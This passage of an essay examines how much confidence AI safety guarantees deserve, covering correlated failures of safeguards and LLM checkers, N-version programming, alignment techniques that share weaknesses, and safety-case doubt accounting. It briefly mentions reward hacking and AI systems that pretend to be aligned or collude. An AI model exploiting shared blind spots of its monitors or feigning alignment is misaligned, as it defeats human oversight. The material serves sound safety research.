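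Expert judgement is another source. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts produces a joint estimate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues adapted it in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) by using language models as the experts. They ran the procedure ten times and reported the mean and the spread. They value it because others can reproduce it and inspect the reasoning, but repeated runs can't reveal a bias that every run shares. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites for human forecasters.

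Some specialists distrust such numbers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. One alternative is to count doubts without weighing them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 7|8 means that the developer has resolved seven of eight known doubts. This avoids false precision, but it doesn't show how seriously the remaining doubt undermines the safety argument.

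*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough numbers because risk managers have nothing better when they cannot avoid a choice. Even without stating a probability, a developer who will accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 and releases a system based on the theorem alone is acting as if the chance of harm from a false premise were below that level.

### Working back from the decision

A developer who can't estimate a quantity can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how bad it would have to be to change the decision. Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider, where the possible harm is the destruction of the Earth, using an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15 percent to stay within that limit. They argue that nobody should assume the second chance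 is that low without a substantive argument, though they don't claim to know what it is.

The same calculation applies to the theorem with the one-in-a-million limit. If the developer accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a false premise would make harm certain, doubt about the premise has to be below 0.01 percent. If a false premise would cause harm only 1 percent of the time, about 1 percent doubt is acceptable.

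A developer can also report the breakdown value of the premise itself, as with the correlation of 0.71 below which one theorem no longer ruled out reward hacking. Take a filter that errs on 0.1 percent of training requests and may err on at most 2 percent in use. The breakdown value of the largest density ratio C is 20. No sample can confirm that C is below 20, but the developer can allow for rare requests that the training data lack by assuming that the filter fails on all of them. If they make up a share s of use, and every other request has a density ratio of at most 10, then

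error rate in use ≤ s + 10 × 0.1 percent

The filter then stays within its limit as long as s is at most 1 percent. Reviewers can estimate s from a random sample of user requests if they can recognise unfamiliar kinds of request.

A breakdown value is more reassuring the further it is from plausible values. If the largest known shift is a factor of 15, a breakdown value of 10,000 leaves a much larger margin for unexpected shifts than one of 20. A breakdown value can also mislead if it depends on a second uncertain quantity, as the figure of 0.71 depends on the divergence.

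The economist Charles Manski's law of decreasing credibility holds that stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less belief. Suppose a developer has 1,000 responses, and graders have checked 900 and found 9 harmful. With no assumption about the other 100, the harmful share of the 1,000 lies between 0.9 and 10.9 percent. If the unchecked responses are at most twice as likely to be harmful as the checked ones, the share lies between 0.9 and 1.1 percent. If they are equally likely to be harmful, it is 1 percent. A developer who reports only the last figure hides how much of its precision comes from the assumption. That assumption would be doubtful if, for example, the graders had skipped the responses that were hardest to judge.

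### Two guarantees instead of one

Developers often combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose either of two guarantees would be enough to prevent harm, and each has a premise with a 5 percent chance of being false. If the premises fail independently, the chance that both are false is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If they always fail together, it is 5 percent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two failures with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

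P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

| Correlation | Chance that both premises are false |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the chance that both guarantees fail. If the safety argument needs both guarantees instead of either one, the chance that at least one premise is false is 9.75 percent if the premises are independent and can reach 10 percent if they are not.

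Doubts about two premises are dependent if learning that one is false would make the other less believable. This is likely to be true of guarantees about training data. A filter calibrated on past attacks and a reward model trained on past requests both rely on the future resembling the past, so users who start to write in code may defeat both.

A second guarantee is most valuable if it still holds when the first one fails. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for this structure. It argues that any black holes would decay quickly. If they did not, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones without harm. If that argument fails too, the survival of dense stars shows that such black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. In the example, the first premise has a 5 percent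 chance of being false. If the second has a 20 percent chance of being false when the first is false, the chance that both are false is 5 × 0.2 = 1 percent.

### Independent programmers, dependent failures

Software engineers faced this question long before AI developers did. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. The promised reliability assumes that the versions fail independently.

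Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this premise with 27 programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote the programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence task, without discussing their work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment and then ran on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests.

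The programs' failures were far from independent. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million tests, whereas the individual failure rates imply about 126 such tests if failures were independent. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and a program from Irvine failed the same 323, though independence predicts less than one shared failure for that pair. Several faults came from the same misunderstanding. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding made the results wrong in borderline cases.

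The result shows that calculations that assume independence can greatly overstate reliability. Knight and Leveson caution that it applies to one small program and does not show that N-version programming is useless. Proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misrepresenting it.

Testing can't easily show whether failures are independent when the required reliability is extreme. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in ten billion runs, and confirming this directly would take tens of billions of tests. Otherwise, they may fail together as often as once in 100,000 runs. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such reliability levels, and that the other arguments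 for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

### Do language models fail together?

Developers often use one language model to check another, but measurements suggest that language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This suggests that the assumption of independent errors won't become more realistic as models improve.

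Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by a standard formula from survey statistics the panel was worth

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

With this correlation, adding more judges could never bring the total above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, and people disagree on many of the items, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings.

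Pairwise correlations can also miss failures that affect a whole group. If three safeguards each fail half the time and any two of them are independent, all three may still fail together a quarter of the time, or never. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs cannot determine the joint failure rate. On a mathematics benchmark, all 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2 percent (95 percent interval, 3.0 to 8.1 percent), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. Faulty answer keys could account for some of the shared failures.

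Choosing a checker from a different company may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues used linear probes on the activations of 15 models to test how often two checkers both accept a false claim. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation also fell, yet joint acceptance rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. This can happen when the new partner makes more errors, which cancels the benefit of the lower correlation.

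Another proposed check needs no labels. Two overseers each judge two opposite statements separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both overseers accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. Counting such cases gives a lower bound on shared error. It can't give a useful upper bound, because without labels the check can't distinguish two overseers that accept the false statement and reject the true one from two that are right.

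A developer with labelled examples can test the safeguards together instead of assuming that they fail independently. If none of 3,000 random attacks gets past both safeguards, the joint failure rate on attacks of that kind is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, however dependent the safeguards are. Showing in the same way that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million attacks.

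### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether alignment techniques share weaknesses. If ten techniques each fail 10 percent of the time and harm requires all ten to fail, the risk of harm is one in ten billion when the failures are independent and 10 percent when they are perfectly correlated.

One study compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail, such as sudden jumps in capability or an AI system that pretends to be aligned. RLHF, a variant with AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization shared almost all their weaknesses. AI debate and representation engineering, which reads and alters concepts in a model's activations, had mostly different ones. Six of the seven techniques depended on alignment training carrying over safely to new situations,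 a premise close to the one behind many coverage guarantees.

These are judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call them highly uncertain. For iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into parts for AI systems, they rule out deception and collusion as weaknesses in their table but call both possible in their text. The comparison is useful for choosing which combinations to test, but it can't supply a correlation for the formula.

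### Recording the doubt in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method requires developers to look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the safety case should record the defeaters and how developers dealt with them, so that readers can judge how much confidence the case deserves.

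Barrett and colleagues apply the method to the claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. While a defeater is open, the claim it affects is unsupported, and so is every claim that rests on that claim. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or assess the risk and explicitly accept what remains as a residual doubt. A false premise about data fits what Bloomfield and Rushby call interior doubt, where a reasoning step is logically valid but does not hold in the actual context of use. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding contextual doubt for outside conditions the developer can't control, such as what attackers will do.

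A useful entry for the filter with a breakdown value of 20 would include that value, the largest density ratio found so far, and a list of the other safeguards that rely on the same training data. It would also include a note that sampling can refute the premise but not confirm it.

Barrett and colleagues describe two ways to calculate confidence in a claim that depends on several components. The product rule multiplies the confidence in each component and assumes that the components are independent. The sum rule subtracts the doubt about each component from 1. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the sum rule too, but its result is a valid lower bound however the doubts are related.

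They tried both rules on a small part of the case, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. With illustrative values, including 60 percent for detection within a day, the product rule gave 20 percent confidence and the sum rule gave zero. For seven equally reliable components to give 95 percent confidence, each needs about 99.3 percent under either rule. If one component carried 5 percent doubt, the other six would have to be certain.

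The arithmetic can also discourage honesty, because stating a premise that carries any doubt lowers the calculated confidence. A thorough case can therefore score worse than one that leaves the same premise unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments for this. Barrett and colleagues criticise these adjustments as subjective, and report that Bloomfield and Rushby advise caution with absolute probabilities and would use them mainly for less critical systems. Comparing the doubts within one case may be more reliable, and it shows which premise to test next.

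Some residual doubts are hard to assess. The cyber case relies on monitoring because nobody can test for attacks of an unknown type. If the monitoring is in doubt, the developer has to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the argument depends less on foreseeing each danger.

### The dispute over what guarantees are worth

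Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure for certifying alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can be sound, complete and fast all at once. One reason is that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, which is a result about the worst case. The other is that a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system may behave exactly like an aligned one on all of them.

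Agarwal illustrates this with systems that output 1 when a number between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold, and calls a system aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answer to every test outside that range. But a single test at 0.05 tells them apart, and a developer who can read the threshold needs no test. The formal version avoids this by setting the standard for alignment only after the verifier has chosen its tests, but a developer would know the standard in advance. The difficulty does apply to large networks, because they offer no such shortcuts.

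Agarwal also shows that any two of the three properties can hold together. For safety, completeness is the one to give up, because a sound test that rejects some aligned systems is less useful but does not certify a dangerous one. Existing tools already provide sound but incomplete tests for limited ranges of inputs.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes the stronger claim that safety through machine learning is a logical contradiction. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they can't list every rule, yet teaching a system to be safe requires examples that only a complete list could provide. This doesn't follow, because a random sample can put an upper bound on a failure rate without anyone listing the cases. Yao also argues that safe policies have zero volume among all possible policies. This alone doesn't make them hard to find, since whole numbers have zero volume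 among the real numbers and are easy to find. Yao's point about rare disasters is more convincing, because a sample that contains no disasters gives little evidence of how a system would handle one.

The opposite view treats a guarantee as quantitative assurance whose number can go straight into a safety case. This is reasonable if the developer can make the guarantee's premise true, for example by drawing test requirements from a fixed program, or if the algorithm runs a sound test of the conditions its proof requires. Even then, the number covers only the harm the theorem defines. Dung and Mai note that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow to exclude some catastrophes, and that developers may not use a provably safe system if it performs worse than its rivals.

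Critics who think guarantees give false comfort can point to how people build safety arguments. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers assessing their own systems may look for evidence of safety instead of judging impartially, and recommend bringing in outside reviewers to look for flaws. Ord and colleagues describe a precedent in physics, where an American accelerator ran for five years on a safety argument with a significant gap. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, but the operators could not have known that when they switched the machine on.

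A theorem can also be valuable as an explanation, even if nobody uses the number it gives. If engineers prove that a bridge withstands every force within certain limits of strength and frequency, they rule out collapse from resonance within those limits, even if they have never heard of resonance. They also learn which forces to measure. The theorem about correlated proxies similarly suggested the chi-squared penalty, which helped in experiments although nobody had measured the true correlation.

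Guidance drawn from a theorem still needs testing. The restricted isometry property (RIP) penalty suggested by Nelson and colleagues' theorem was expected to make sparse autoencoders (SAEs) agree more with each other, but it made those trained on their language model agree less.
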